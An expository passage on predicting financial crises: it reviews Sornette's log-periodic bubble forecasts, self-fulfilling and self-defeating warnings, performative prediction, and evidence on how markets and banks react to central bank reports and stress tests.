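The best of the group's public forecasts was for Shanghai shares in 2009. On 10 July, Sornette and his colleagues published two windows for the end of the bubble, 17–27 July and 10 July to 10 August. The market dropped by more than 5% on 29 July, recovered to a peak on 4 August and then slumped, ending August down 22%. According to Jiang and colleagues, this was the largest fall that month among 89 share indices worldwide.

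The peak came eight days after the narrower window but inside the wider one. The forecast was a success, since its date was public and the fall was serious, but one such result is not strong evidence. If a fall of this size had been certain to start within the next six months, a random 31-day window would have caught its start about 17% of the time.

The prediction was less certain than the team's stated probabilities implied. The team gave the wider window an 80% chance of being right, but that window was the range of dates from ten fitted curves. Five days later, the team repeated the analysis with newer prices and narrowed the window to 19 July to 3 August, which would have missed the peak by a day. It did not publish this version at the time. Researchers at the bank BNP Paribas Fortis reached similar dates using their own version of the method, so others can reproduce the calculation.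 However, two groups that fit the same formula to the same prices will tend to make the same mistakes.

The 2007 forecast for China was weaker. In early September, Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou concluded that Chinese shares were in a bubble that would end in early 2008. Sornette announced this at a hedge fund conference in Stockholm on 18 October, but the Shanghai index had peaked two days before, months earlier than he had forecast. The fund managers told him that the government would not allow a crash before the Beijing Olympics in August 2008. Sornette was right about the danger, as an index of Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong fell by 77% within a year of its November peak.

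Jiang and colleagues showed that the peaks of 2007 fell inside windows calculated from earlier prices. They made the calculation after the crash, so it shows what the method could have produced rather than what anyone forecast.

Yan and colleagues report an 80% window of 17 May to 14 July 2008 for the end of the oil bubble. The price peaked on 3 July and began falling steeply on 11 July. The group had analysed the bubble that June, but it calculated this window after the crash, using prices up to 23 May, which makes the result less convincing than the one for Shanghai. As in the Financial Bubble Experiment, the group also excluded any curve that put the end more than six months away.

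Whether the housing forecasts succeeded depends partly on what counts as the end of a bubble. The group counts mid-2004 as the peak of the British bubble. Price growth slowed around then, but British house prices kept rising until 2007, so a homeowner who sold in 2004 to avoid a crash would have sold well before the peak. The American forecast fits better, since prices there peaked around mid-2006. But the title of the 2003 paper that contained the British forecast placed the bubble "in the UK but not in the USA". That may have been correct if the American bubble developed later, but a full record would include it as a case where the model produced no warning three years before the peak.

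### The forecast that failed

In 2002 the group made a forecast that went badly wrong. *The US 2000-2002 Market Descent* (Sornette and Zhou, 2002) fitted a log-periodic curve to the fall in American shares since August 2000. The curve described an "antibubble", a decline in which the oscillations slow over time, and closely resembled the fall in Japanese shares that had begun about 11 years earlier.

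Sornette's *Critical Market Crashes* (2003) describes a forecast that shares would rise until the end of 2002 or early 2003 and then fall severely until the first half of 2004. The researchers reaffirmed it in May 2003 in *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent*. The severe fall never came. American shares rose strongly in 2003, and an investor who had sold on the forecast would have missed the recovery.

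Critics, including the economists Thomas Lux and J. Barkley Rosser, took this as evidence that the model could not forecast crashes. Sornette and his co-authors replied in 2009 that the prediction had been about how long a decline would last, which is a different problem from predicting when a bubble will end. They compared predicting the end of a bubble to predicting a birth from the course of a pregnancy. Predicting the length of a decline, they argued, is more like predicting an adult's death from medical records, because many outside events can cut a decline short.

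A failed antibubble forecast is not a direct test of the bubble model, because the critical time in the bubble formula is in the future, while in the antibubble formula it is the start of the decline, and the formula does not give an end date. But both rely on the same account of traders copying one another, and the failure counts against the claim that log-periodic curves show where such a market is heading. Separating the two models would also mean leaving antibubble successes out of the bubble model's record, including Sornette's correct 1999 forecast that Japan's Nikkei index would recover.

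The group's second defence was that the decline had continued in other currencies. Zhou and Sornette, in *Testing the Stability of the 2000 US Stock Market "Antibubble"*, found that the pattern had ended in dollars but was still present when they measured American shares in euros, pounds or gold. They suggested that the Federal Reserve's interest rate cuts had lifted share prices in dollars while weakening the dollar. This account is plausible, and the group did not claim that it made the failed forecast a success. It suggests that a change in policy can undo a forecast, which would be equally true of forecasts about bubbles.

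The same paper shows that high statistical confidence can be misleading. Zhou and Sornette tested whether a more complicated version of the formula fitted the decline better. A standard test put the probability that the improvement was due to chance at about 8 in a trillion on daily prices and 1.3% on weekly prices. They then built 1,000 artificial series by shuffling month-long blocks of the errors from the simpler formula, which preserved some of the day-to-day dependence in real prices. Measured against these series, the probability was 11%, too high for most researchers to accept the result. The standard test assumes that each day's error is independent, which is far from true of share prices. Zhou and Sornette deserve credit for reporting the 11% figure, which is a good reason to distrust very small probabilities elsewhere in the log-periodic literature.

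### A test on rebounds

Yan, Woodard and Sornette tried a more systematic test, of rebounds rather than crashes. They reasoned that panic selling can feed on itself just as enthusiastic buying can, producing a "negative bubble" in which prices fall faster and faster until they recover. The formula is the same except that the main term changes sign.

One study fitted the log-periodic formula to 11,662 overlapping stretches of the S&P 500 between 1950 and June 2009. It defined a rebound as any day with the lowest closing price for 200 days on either side. The researchers used the data from before 1975 to find which features of the fitted curves tended to appear near rebounds. They combined these features into an alarm index between 0 and 1 and tested it on the years after 1975. When the index crossed a threshold, the alarm stayed on for a further 40 days.

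They plotted the results in an error diagram, which shows the share of rebounds missed against the share of time the alarm was on. It resembles a ROC curve, except that a useful method lies below the diagonal, as this one did. The researchers called the result highly significant, but they did not publish a formal significance test or a count of the rebounds with the curves.

Separating the earlier data from the later data makes this a better test than most of the group's case studies. But random alarms are easy to beat. By definition, a rebound starts from the lowest price in a long period, so it normally follows a fall. A simple rule that sounds an alarm whenever shares have dropped sharply might also do better than random alarms. Showing that the log-periodic pattern adds anything would require comparing the model with such a rule. Even then, the result would apply only to the end of declines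 and would not show that the model can date the end of a bubble.

The most useful tests would come from people outside the group. Gustavsson, Levén and Sjögren published one in 2016, with mixed results.

### Recent studies and AI shares

Some recent work still focuses on explaining past bubbles. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets*, the 2025 study of Iranian shares, looked for log-periodic waves in two Tehran bubbles, from 2019–20 and 2022–23. It compared the strength of the waves with those in 100 artificial series for each of several kinds of noise. In the first bubble the pattern was weak. Simple random noise was unlikely to explain it, but the study could not rule out noise in which successive values are related or extreme values are common. This is a serious gap because real share prices have extreme movements. The waves were clearer in the second bubble. Both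 bubbles had already ended, so the study does not test whether anyone could have forecast them.

*Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025) combines the log-periodic formula with machine learning to design a trading strategy. If such a strategy makes money, it will be hard to tell how much the formula contributed unless someone also tests the strategy without it.

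The same study mentions a rival method from 2015 by the economists Phillips, Shi and Yu, which looks for explosive growth in prices without fitting any oscillations. In American share prices, its signal typically strengthened two to three months before a bubble collapsed. The method would be a natural benchmark for the log-periodic model, since both look for unsustainable growth, though only the log-periodic model predicts when it will end.

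Any log-periodic forecast for AI-related shares needs the same checks. In Greenwood and colleagues' industry data, 53% of very large run-ups ended in a crash within two years. If AI shares had the same odds, and a crash was equally likely to begin at any point in those two years, the chance of it beginning in any given two-month window would be about 4%. A forecaster who published such a window in advance and was right would deserve some attention.

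If twelve forecasters each picked a different two-month period, a crash in any of those periods would make one of them right, even if none had any skill. Judging a successful forecast would therefore require knowing how many other people had made forecasts and whether the successful forecaster had made others. Separate forecasts for several AI companies would add little evidence of skill, because their shares would probably fall together.

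## How can a public warning change the event it predicts?

A public warning can change what happens next in four main ways. Suppose a central bank announces that banks are dangerously exposed to falling house prices. The banks may raise enough capital to avert a crisis. Depositors may withdraw so much money that they cause one. Traders may sell bank shares at once, after which the warning no longer helps predict the shares' returns. Lenders may move loans to companies that the official statistics leave out, so the statistics improve while the danger remains. Several of these can happen together, and all of them distort the record people use to judge warnings.

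### Warnings that avert a crisis or cause one

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast published with enough authority would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. A warning can defeat itself in the same way as a traffic forecast. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up.

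The sociologist Robert Merton studied predictions that come true because people believe them, unlike predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which have no effect on its orbit. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton pointed out that whoever spread the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof of having been right.

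A self-fulfilling warning is hard to distinguish from one that was simply correct. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, suggests asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. Nobody can rerun a bank failure, so economic historians check whether the bank's earlier finances predicted it, and treat the failures they cannot explain this way as possible panics. The long-run study of American banks found that a bank's condition predicted well whether it would fail. This suggests that panics seldom destroy healthy banks, although a run could still make a weak one fail sooner.

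A warning can avert an event or cause it, depending on how people act when they expect others to react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, and depositors who fear a run are trackers. A warning about a bank can reach both supervisors, who try to prevent its failure, and depositors, who may hasten it. This is the main argument for giving some warnings in private, as the IMF does.

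The investor George Soros has a broader idea, reflexivity, in which people's beliefs about a system and the system's behavior influence each other, even if nobody publishes a forecast. In *Remarks delivered at the Institute for Human Sciences*, Soros (1995) separated a "cognitive function", by which reality shapes people's thinking, from a "participating function", by which their decisions shape reality. When a bank lends against a house, for example, it judges the loan by the house's price, but its lending also helps push that price up.

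Soros (2014) conceded in *Fallibility, reflexivity and the human uncertainty principle* that critics who call reflexivity obvious are right up to a point, but complained that economists had ignored it anyway. Reflexivity describes well how a boom can feed on itself, but it is less useful to a forecaster, who needs to know how strong the influence is in a particular case.

### Traders who use up a signal

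If traders believe a warning that share prices will fall, they will try to sell first. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) lists share price forecasts among the predictions that change what they predict, because forecasts affect trading, which affects prices.

Suppose a share trades at 100, and a trusted indicator then shows that it is equally likely to fall to 60 within a year or stay at 100. The average outcome is 80, so traders sell until the price is close to 80. From there the share will either lose 25% or gain 25%. A large fall is still quite possible, but selling is no longer profitable on average. Similarly, in the US industry data, a crash was much more likely after a steep run-up, but average returns roughly matched the market's.

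Forecasts that name a date are especially likely to become wrong when traders act on them. If enough traders believed that a bubble would end in March, they would sell in February, and the forecast would be wrong about the date even though it had caused the fall. This effect matters less to regulators, because selling bank shares early does not reduce what households owe. Regulators can still use a credit indicator to detect danger to banks after traders have acted on it.

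### Rules and targets that change the indicator

Indicators can also stop working when officials start to use them. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made an argument now known as the Lucas critique: statistical relationships in past data depend on how people behaved under the policies of the time, so when policy changes, people make different decisions and the relationships change too. The standard example is the Phillips curve, the finding that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When governments tried to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, workers and firms came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices, so the benefit faded.

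The critique applies to the credit-to-GDP gap, whose threshold of 9 is based mostly on data from before regulators acted on the gap. Once banks know that a high gap will bring higher capital requirements, they may lend more cautiously during a boom or rush to lend before the requirements take effect. In either case, a gap of 9 no longer indicates quite the same risk of a crisis as it did in the historical data.

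Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made a related point about British monetary policy in 1975. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when officials rely on it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that any measure used as a target tends to stop measuring what it used to. Lucas's argument requires only that people adapt to a new policy, while Goodhart's law also covers cases where people try to influence the indicator itself.

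Suppose a country's credit-to-GDP gap is 12 points. If lenders move loans worth 4% of GDP to funds that the statistics do not cover, the measured gap drops to 8 points and the warning disappears, but borrowers owe as much as before. Loan sales by British banks before 2007 had a similar effect on the gap calculated from bank lending alone, although the banks were not trying to manipulate the measure.

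A regulator who sees an indicator improve after a warning can't be sure that the danger has passed, because people may be managing the indicator. It helps to check a second measure that nobody has a reason to manage, such as how many borrowers are falling behind on their payments.

### A forecast that allows for the reaction

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued that public forecasts need not defeat themselves, because a forecaster can allow for people's reactions in advance. A self-consistent forecast remains correct after people have reacted to it.

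Let *p* be the announced probability of a crash and *R*(*p*) the true probability once people have heard the announcement. The forecaster needs a value of *p* for which *R*(*p*) = *p*. Suppose a crash has a 60% chance if nobody expects it, and that people who hear a warning take precautions, so that

*R*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*.

In a simple example, the risk of a crash is 60% without a warning, and precautions lower it by half a percentage point for every point of risk the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 60%, precautions cut the risk to 30% and the forecast is wrong. The forecast is right only if the announced probability *p* satisfies *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

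When there is only one number to forecast, it is simple to prove that some forecast will stay correct after it is announced. On a square graph with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, the reaction is a line from the left edge to the right edge. If the line has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. For forecasts of several quantities, Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to more dimensions.

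A forecaster who does not know how people will react to a warning might look for the right probability by trial and error, each time announcing the probability that resulted from the previous announcement. The table shows what happens with three invented reactions. In the second, people react three times as strongly as in the first, though the risk cannot fall below zero. In the third, the warning spreads panic.

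| Announcement | Precautions, 0.6 − 0.5*p* | Strong precautions, 0.6 − 1.5*p* | Panic, 0.1 + 0.8*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2nd | 30% | 0% | 58% |
| 3rd | 45% | 60% | 56% |
| 4th | 38% | 0% | 55% |
| 5th | 41% | 60% | 54% |
| Self-consistent forecast | 40% | 24% | 50% |

With moderate precautions, the error halves each time and the announcements settle at 40%. With strong precautions, they swing between 60% and zero forever, because a high forecast makes everyone careful, which lowers the next forecast and makes everyone careless again. A forecast of 24% would be self-consistent, but this method never reaches it.

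Smaller revisions would solve the problem. If the forecaster moves only halfway towards the latest result each time, the announcements go from 60% to 30%, 22.5% and 24.4%, and soon settle at 24%. Palacio-Vera found a similar effect in a model where the public does the revising. Behaviour swung back and forth indefinitely when everyone was a hermit and fully corrected the last error, but the swings died out when people corrected only part of it.

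In the panic example, a forecast of 50% is self-consistent, but a responsible official would not want to publish it. If silence has the same effect as announcing a risk of zero, the risk without a warning is only 10%. Publishing the forecast would add 40 percentage points to the risk, and the forecast would be accurate only because of that increase.

### What the theorem assumes

The 1954 result shows that a correct public forecast can exist, contrary to Morgenstern's claim, but not that anyone can find it. As Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster has to know the whole reaction, including how many people will believe the forecast. If people take only half of the precautions in the first example, the risk becomes 0.6 − 0.25*p*. Announcing 40% then leaves a risk of 50%, and the self-consistent forecast is 48%.

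The theorem's main weakness as a guide to financial warnings is that trial and error works only if the forecaster can see the true probability after each announcement. An election pollster gets a result every few years, but a country may go decades between banking crises, and the occurrence of a crisis doesn't show how likely it was. People's reactions to warnings would also probably change before a forecaster had learned to predict them.

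The proof also requires the reaction to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites an objection by Richard Henshel, who thought that social reactions are rarely so smooth. Officials often act when an indicator crosses a threshold. Suppose a regulator steps in if the announced risk is 50% or more, cutting the true risk from 60% to 20%. Any announcement below 50% is too low because the true risk stays at 60%, and any announcement of 50% or more is too high because the true risk falls to 20%, so no self-consistent forecast exists. A policy that takes effect gradually, like the countercyclical capital buffer, makes such jumps less likely.

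In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gets around jumps by choosing the forecast partly at random. In the threshold example, the forecaster could announce just under 50% three times out of four and exactly 50% the rest of the time. The regulator would then step in a quarter of the time, and the average risk would be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. If the forecasts were rounded to 50%, a crash would follow them half the time.

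Perdomo also proved that a forecaster can learn to make such forecasts without knowing the reaction in advance, as long as the reaction stays the same. But the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many observations. That may be practical for a school predicting which of its thousands of pupils will drop out, but not for a central bank predicting crises. It would also be strange for a central bank to let chance decide whether a regulator acts.

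In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even when the economy works smoothly, a statistically correct public forecast may be impossible unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

The 1954 papers nevertheless had a large influence on economics. John Muth built on them in 1961 when he developed rational expectations, the assumption that people's expectations match, on average, the forecasts of the relevant economic theory. In effect, it assumes that everyone has already found the self-consistent forecast. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, both Modigliani and Simon viewed rational expectations negatively.

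### Performative prediction

In 2020, Perdomo and other computer scientists introduced a general theory of "performative prediction", their term for predictions that influence the outcomes they aim to predict. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The theory covers models that make many predictions at once. Let *θ* stand for the settings of such a model, and D(*θ*) for the data that result when people use it. Risk(*θ*, D) is the model's average error on data D. A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data it has produced, so that

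*θ* minimises Risk(*θ*′, D(*θ*)) over all possible settings *θ*′.

A model is optimal if it has the smallest error after taking into account that each model produces its own data, so that

*θ* minimises Risk(*θ*, D(*θ*)).

The self-consistent forecasts in the table are stable because each is the best forecast given the risk it creates, but they need not be optimal. Suppose the forecaster's score is the average squared error of the forecast, counting a crash as 1 and no crash as 0. In the panic example, this score is 0.1 + 0.6*p*(1 − *p*).

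| Announced risk | Resulting risk | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The self-consistent forecast of 50% scores worst, because an event with even odds is the hardest to predict. A forecaster who cared only about the score would do equally well by denying the danger or by causing a panic with an announcement that a crash is certain. Perdomo proved in 2025 that forecasts can match outcomes almost perfectly and still be the least accurate available. This result is an important objection to the 1954 reply, which treated agreement between forecast and outcome as the goal.

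Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce a forecast's error. Learning means predicting the world better as it is, and steering means pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. People normally reward forecasters for accuracy to encourage learning, but when a forecast strongly influences events, the same reward can encourage steering. An official warning should therefore be judged by the harm that follows it as well as by its accuracy.

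Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated retraining, the equivalent of revising the announcement, leads to a stable model. Retraining converges when *εβ*/*γ* is below one, where *ε* is how sensitive the data are to the model, *β* is how sensitive the error function is to the data, and *γ* is how sharply the error grows as the model moves away from its best settings. In the crash examples, this ratio is the size of the reaction, ignoring its sign. Repeated revisions settle down for moderate precautions, where the ratio is 0.5, and for panic, where it is 0.8, but not for strong precautions, where it is 1.5.

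*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that there can be several stable models, and that under certain conditions a stable model is nearly as good as the optimal one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can also be far worse than the optimal one, and developed methods for finding the optimal model directly.

In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) found that the more a forecaster's predictions change the world, the less the forecaster can learn from it. In the worst case, the people in the forecaster's sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. A bank supervisor might face a mild version of this if the large banks it watches closely cut back after a warning and smaller lenders expanded to take their place.

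### When a regulator watches market prices

Supervisors often use the prices of a bank's shares and bonds as a warning sign, since investors may know things that supervisors do not. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) showed in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* that using prices this way can make them less informative.

In a simplified version of their model, investors know what a bank is worth, but the regulator does not. The regulator wants to help any bank worth less than 50, and its help adds 20 to the bank's value. A bank worth 40 will therefore trade at 60 if investors expect a rescue. A healthy bank worth 60 will also trade at 60, because investors expect no rescue. A regulator who sees a price of 60 cannot tell which bank it is, and the same is true of every price between 50 and 70. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, called this a "hall-of-mirrors" effect.

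If the regulator knew only the price, the problem would have no solution. If both banks had a price of 60, the regulator would have to treat them alike, and investors, who know which bank is which, would then value them differently. If the prices differed, the regulator could tell the banks apart and help only the weak one, which would make their prices equal again. Bond and colleagues suggest that in practice, trading might break down for some banks because dealers would lose money by quoting a price.

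The regulator can avoid this problem if its own information is accurate enough. The two banks that share a price always differ by 20 in true value, so an examination that is never wrong by more than 10 can tell them apart. An examiner who estimates a bank's value at 45, give or take 8, knows that it is not worth 60. Market prices therefore work best as an addition to bank examinations and are a poor substitute for them.

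When the examiner's error is only slightly below that limit, the regulator may still rescue too many banks. If investors expect it to rescue some banks just above the cut-off, those banks' share prices rise towards those of weak banks. The regulator then finds it harder to tell the two groups apart and makes the mistaken rescues that investors expected.

The difficulty arises only when intervention raises the price of the security the regulator watches. If the regulator sells a failing bank's assets cheaply to repay depositors, shareholders lose. Investors who expect this push a weak bank's shares down further, so the price remains a clear signal. Bond and colleagues also suggest that regulators watch several securities, publish what they know, or create a security that pays out if they intervene. Its price would show how strongly investors expected intervention.

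The model may be too optimistic in assuming that investors' knowledge always reaches the price. In *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, Bond and Goldstein (2009) found that intervention based on prices can reduce speculators' incentive to trade on what they know. Someone who discovers that a bank is weak may gain little by selling its shares if the falling price prompts a rescue that pushes it back up.

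### Why a warning that works looks like a false alarm

The usual scoring method counts an averted crisis as a false alarm. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 quarters, 200 of which precede a crisis, and an indicator that catches 80% of those 200. The second column assumes that governments act on the warnings and avert half of the crises the indicator caught. The third assumes they avert all the crises it caught.

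| | Nobody acts | Half of warned crises averted | All warned crises averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-crisis quarters | 200 | 120 | 40 |
| Pre-crisis quarters with a warning | 160 | 80 | 0 |
| Calm quarters | 800 | 880 | 960 |
| Calm quarters with a warning | 164 | 244 | 324 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 21% | 28% | 34% |
| Chance of crisis, given a warning | 49% | 25% | 0% |

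The indicator detects danger equally well in all three columns, but its noise-to-signal ratio rises from about 26% to 42% when governments avert half of the warned crises. When they avert all of them, every warning counts as a false alarm, and the only crises left are ones the indicator missed. A statistician who knew nothing about the policy would conclude the indicator was worse than useless. If officials then stopped using it, the crises would return, much as the forecasts under strong precautions swing between 60% and zero.

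A warning that causes panic instead improves the forecaster's record. In the panic example, an institution that repeatedly announced a 50% risk would see a crash half the time and appear to be an excellent forecaster, although most of those crashes would not have happened without the warnings. Conventional scores therefore tend to favour harmful warnings over helpful ones when people react strongly.

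Research outside finance shows why counting hits as averted events does not correct the score. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) simulated an alert system whose alerts led to action. Under one way of scoring, the number of correct alerts was sometimes much larger than the number of events prevented and sometimes much smaller.

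*Data-driven prediction and prevention of extreme events* (2015) describes a simulated physical system in which a small intervention followed each warning. The paper counted 188 of 262 warnings as correct, but the system would have produced only about 31 extreme events without the interventions. Some interventions only delayed an event, which then set off more warnings. In finance, emergency lending could likewise postpone a bank's failure several times, and each postponement might look like a separate success.

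Measuring a warning's success requires estimating what would have happened without it. A forecaster can help by publishing two figures, such as a 60% risk if nobody acts and a 40% risk after the expected response. Researchers can check the second figure against outcomes over many forecasts, but they can check the first only if some people fail to respond.

A forecaster's claim to have averted a crisis should be believed only if there is evidence that someone acted differently because of the warning, and that the change was large enough to affect the outcome. The best evidence would come from comparing banks or countries that acted on a warning with similar ones that did not. If those that did not act suffered more crises, the false alarms among those that did would look more like successes.

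## Do markets, banks and governments react to warnings in practice?

Reactions to warnings are easiest to measure in share prices, because exchanges record prices every day and central banks usually announce in advance when their reports will appear. Banks' reactions are harder to see, and governments' are harder still, because a minister who tightens a rule usually has several reasons and rarely says which one mattered.

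### Bank shares after central banks' reports

In *Central bank communication on financial stability*, Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2011) studied 367 financial stability reports and 768 speeches and interviews by governors, from 37 central banks between 1996 and September 2009. Software counted the optimistic and pessimistic words in each text, and the researchers sorted the texts into thirds by score. A "pessimistic" report was therefore gloomier than most but did not necessarily warn of a crisis.

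They compared how the country's financial shares moved after each report with how they would probably have moved without it. They estimated the latter from global financial shares, the local market's recent trend and volatility, and a few other factors, using only days with no report or speech within 60 days on either side. The difference between the actual and predicted return is the excess return. It averaged 0.27% in the direction of the report's tone on the day of release, and 1.27% over 25 trading days.

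The reaction to good news was very different from the reaction to bad news, as the average excess returns show.

| Trading days, starting with the release | Pessimistic reports | Neutral reports | Optimistic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33% | −0.09% | 0.20% |
| 4 | −0.73% | 0.12% | 0.37% |
| 25 | −0.28% | 0.69% | 2.18% |
| 60 | 0.62% | 2.66% | 2.87% |

None of the averages for pessimistic reports is statistically distinguishable from zero. Shares did worse than predicted over the first four days in 61% of cases, so there was probably some initial reaction, but it soon faded. Investors may already have known about the problems, since bank shares had been unusually volatile in the weeks before pessimistic reports.

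The 60-day figures look unreliable because shares beat the prediction by almost as much after neutral reports as after optimistic ones, when a neutral report should leave prices near the prediction. The method probably underestimates growth over long periods. The 25-day figures are more believable, although the same error may inflate them a little.

Before the crisis began in September 2007, pessimistic reports seem to have had more effect. Twenty-five days after they were published, shares were below their predicted level in 61% of cases, by an average of about 1.1%, though that average is still not statistically reliable. After optimistic reports in the same period, shares rose 2.7% more than predicted. Central banks' reports had grown steadily more optimistic from 2000 until early 2006, so if the estimates are right, they were helping to push up bank shares during the boom that led to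 the crisis.

Born and colleagues found little sign that pessimistic reports cause panic. In 60% of cases, volatility was lower in the 25 days after such a report than in the 25 days before it. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because turbulent markets tend to calm down. The reports were also routine and carefully worded, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a central bank announced that a particular bank was in trouble.

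Central bank governors tend to speak about financial stability when markets are already falling. Over the 20 trading days before a speech or interview on the subject, bank shares had fallen by 2.2% on average, whereas in ordinary periods they rose by 0.9%. Shares also tended to fall afterwards, but by less than predicted, so the later falls don't show that the speeches did harm. During the crisis, optimistic speeches were followed by an excess gain of 3.6% over 25 days.

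Researchers cannot tell from share prices whose beliefs a warning changed. The economists Johannes Beutel, Norbert Metiu and Valentin Stockerl addressed this in 2021 with an experiment in which randomly chosen survey participants received a central bank's warning. Those who received it thought a financial crisis was more likely and wanted to hold fewer risky assets. This is good evidence that warnings can change behaviour when people read them. Few people read financial stability reports, which may be why the effect on prices is hard to find.

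### Traders and published patterns

Professional traders do read research that might make them money. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 published patterns that seemed to predict which shares would outperform, such as momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. For each pattern they calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of shares it favoured most and betting against the fifth it favoured least.

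Such a return can shrink after publication for two reasons. The pattern may have been partly luck, because researchers try many ideas and publish the ones that worked. Traders may also learn about the pattern and buy the favoured shares until they are no longer cheap. To separate the two effects, McLean and Pontiff used the delay between the end of a study's data and the study's publication, which averaged 56 months. Any return due to luck should disappear as soon as the original data end, but most traders cannot act on a pattern until they hear of it.

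| | Average monthly return | Fall from original return |
|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | 0.58% | – |
| After the data end, before publication | 0.43% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.25% | 58% |

Some traders see drafts before publication, so the two researchers treat 26% as the most that luck can explain. That leaves at least 32 percentage points for trading. Other evidence supports this. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares concerned, and investors placed more bets against the shares that a pattern predicted would do poorly. Returns fell less for shares that were risky or hard to trade, which luck alone would not explain.

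*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a later paper, tested both explanations on a large set of published patterns and found a larger role for luck. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the differences in how much the patterns' risk-adjusted returns fell, with newer patterns losing more. That could mean traders now react faster or researchers have searched the data harder. But the other important variables, including how many steps it takes to calculate the pattern, supported luck as the explanation. The 32 points are therefore best read as an estimate that depends on the method, and the true effect of trading could be smaller.

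McLean and Pontiff studied patterns that predict which shares will do better than others and left out those that predict the whole market, so their result applies only indirectly to crash warnings. Even after publication, the patterns they studied kept about 40% of their original return. Betting against a whole boom is riskier than trading one share against another, because the trader can run out of money before the boom ends. Trading should therefore erode a crash indicator's predictive power more slowly than it erodes these patterns.

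### When banks can prepare for the test

Banks have a stronger reason to react when a warning determines how much capital they need. Each year the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020 the result of this stress test has helped set each bank's capital requirement. For example, if a bank's main capital ratio fell from 12% to 8.5% in the hypothetical recession, the bank would need a buffer of 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets, plus an allowance for planned dividends.

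A bank can do better in a stress test by becoming safer or by looking safer, and there is evidence of both. Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found in 2018 that tested banks reduced their lending, especially to riskier borrowers, which is roughly what a supervisor would hope for. But Kristle Cortés and colleagues found in 2020 that where tested banks had cut small-business lending, smaller banks gained market share and total lending did not fall, so some of the risk had apparently moved to banks outside the test.

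In 2020, Marcia Millon Cornett and colleagues found signs that banks were window-dressing for stress tests. Tested banks' capital ratios rose more than other banks' in the quarter when a test began, and the difference reversed afterwards. A temporary improvement like this makes the test result less informative about the rest of the year.

Banks can prepare for a stress test more easily when they can predict the result. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala showed that the losses the Federal Reserve projected for individual banks in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those it projected in 2014. This could be because the same banks were risky in both years, but it still means that a bank could make a good guess at its next result without seeing the Fed's models.

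For years the Federal Reserve kept the details of those models secret, partly to stop banks from tailoring their portfolios to them. Banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that it was unlawful to set requirements with models the public could not examine. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models and invite comments on them, major changes to them and each year's scenarios. In February 2026, with the disclosure rule still a proposal, it decided to keep banks' existing stress buffers until 2027 so that it could consider the comments before calculating new ones.

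Supporters of disclosure say that requirements have jumped from year to year for reasons banks could not check, and that outsiders may find mistakes. Another argument for disclosure comes from a theoretical model by Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, in which secrecy can discourage useful lending because a bank that does not know how the test will treat a loan may decide not to make it.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has pressed the main objection, that disclosure would make the tests easier to game. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 6% in a real recession, but the model wrongly predicts 2% for one of them. A bank that knows this can move $10 billion from the other kind into that one and cut its projected loss by $400 million without becoming any safer. If every large bank did the same, they would all hold the loans whose losses the model most underestimates.

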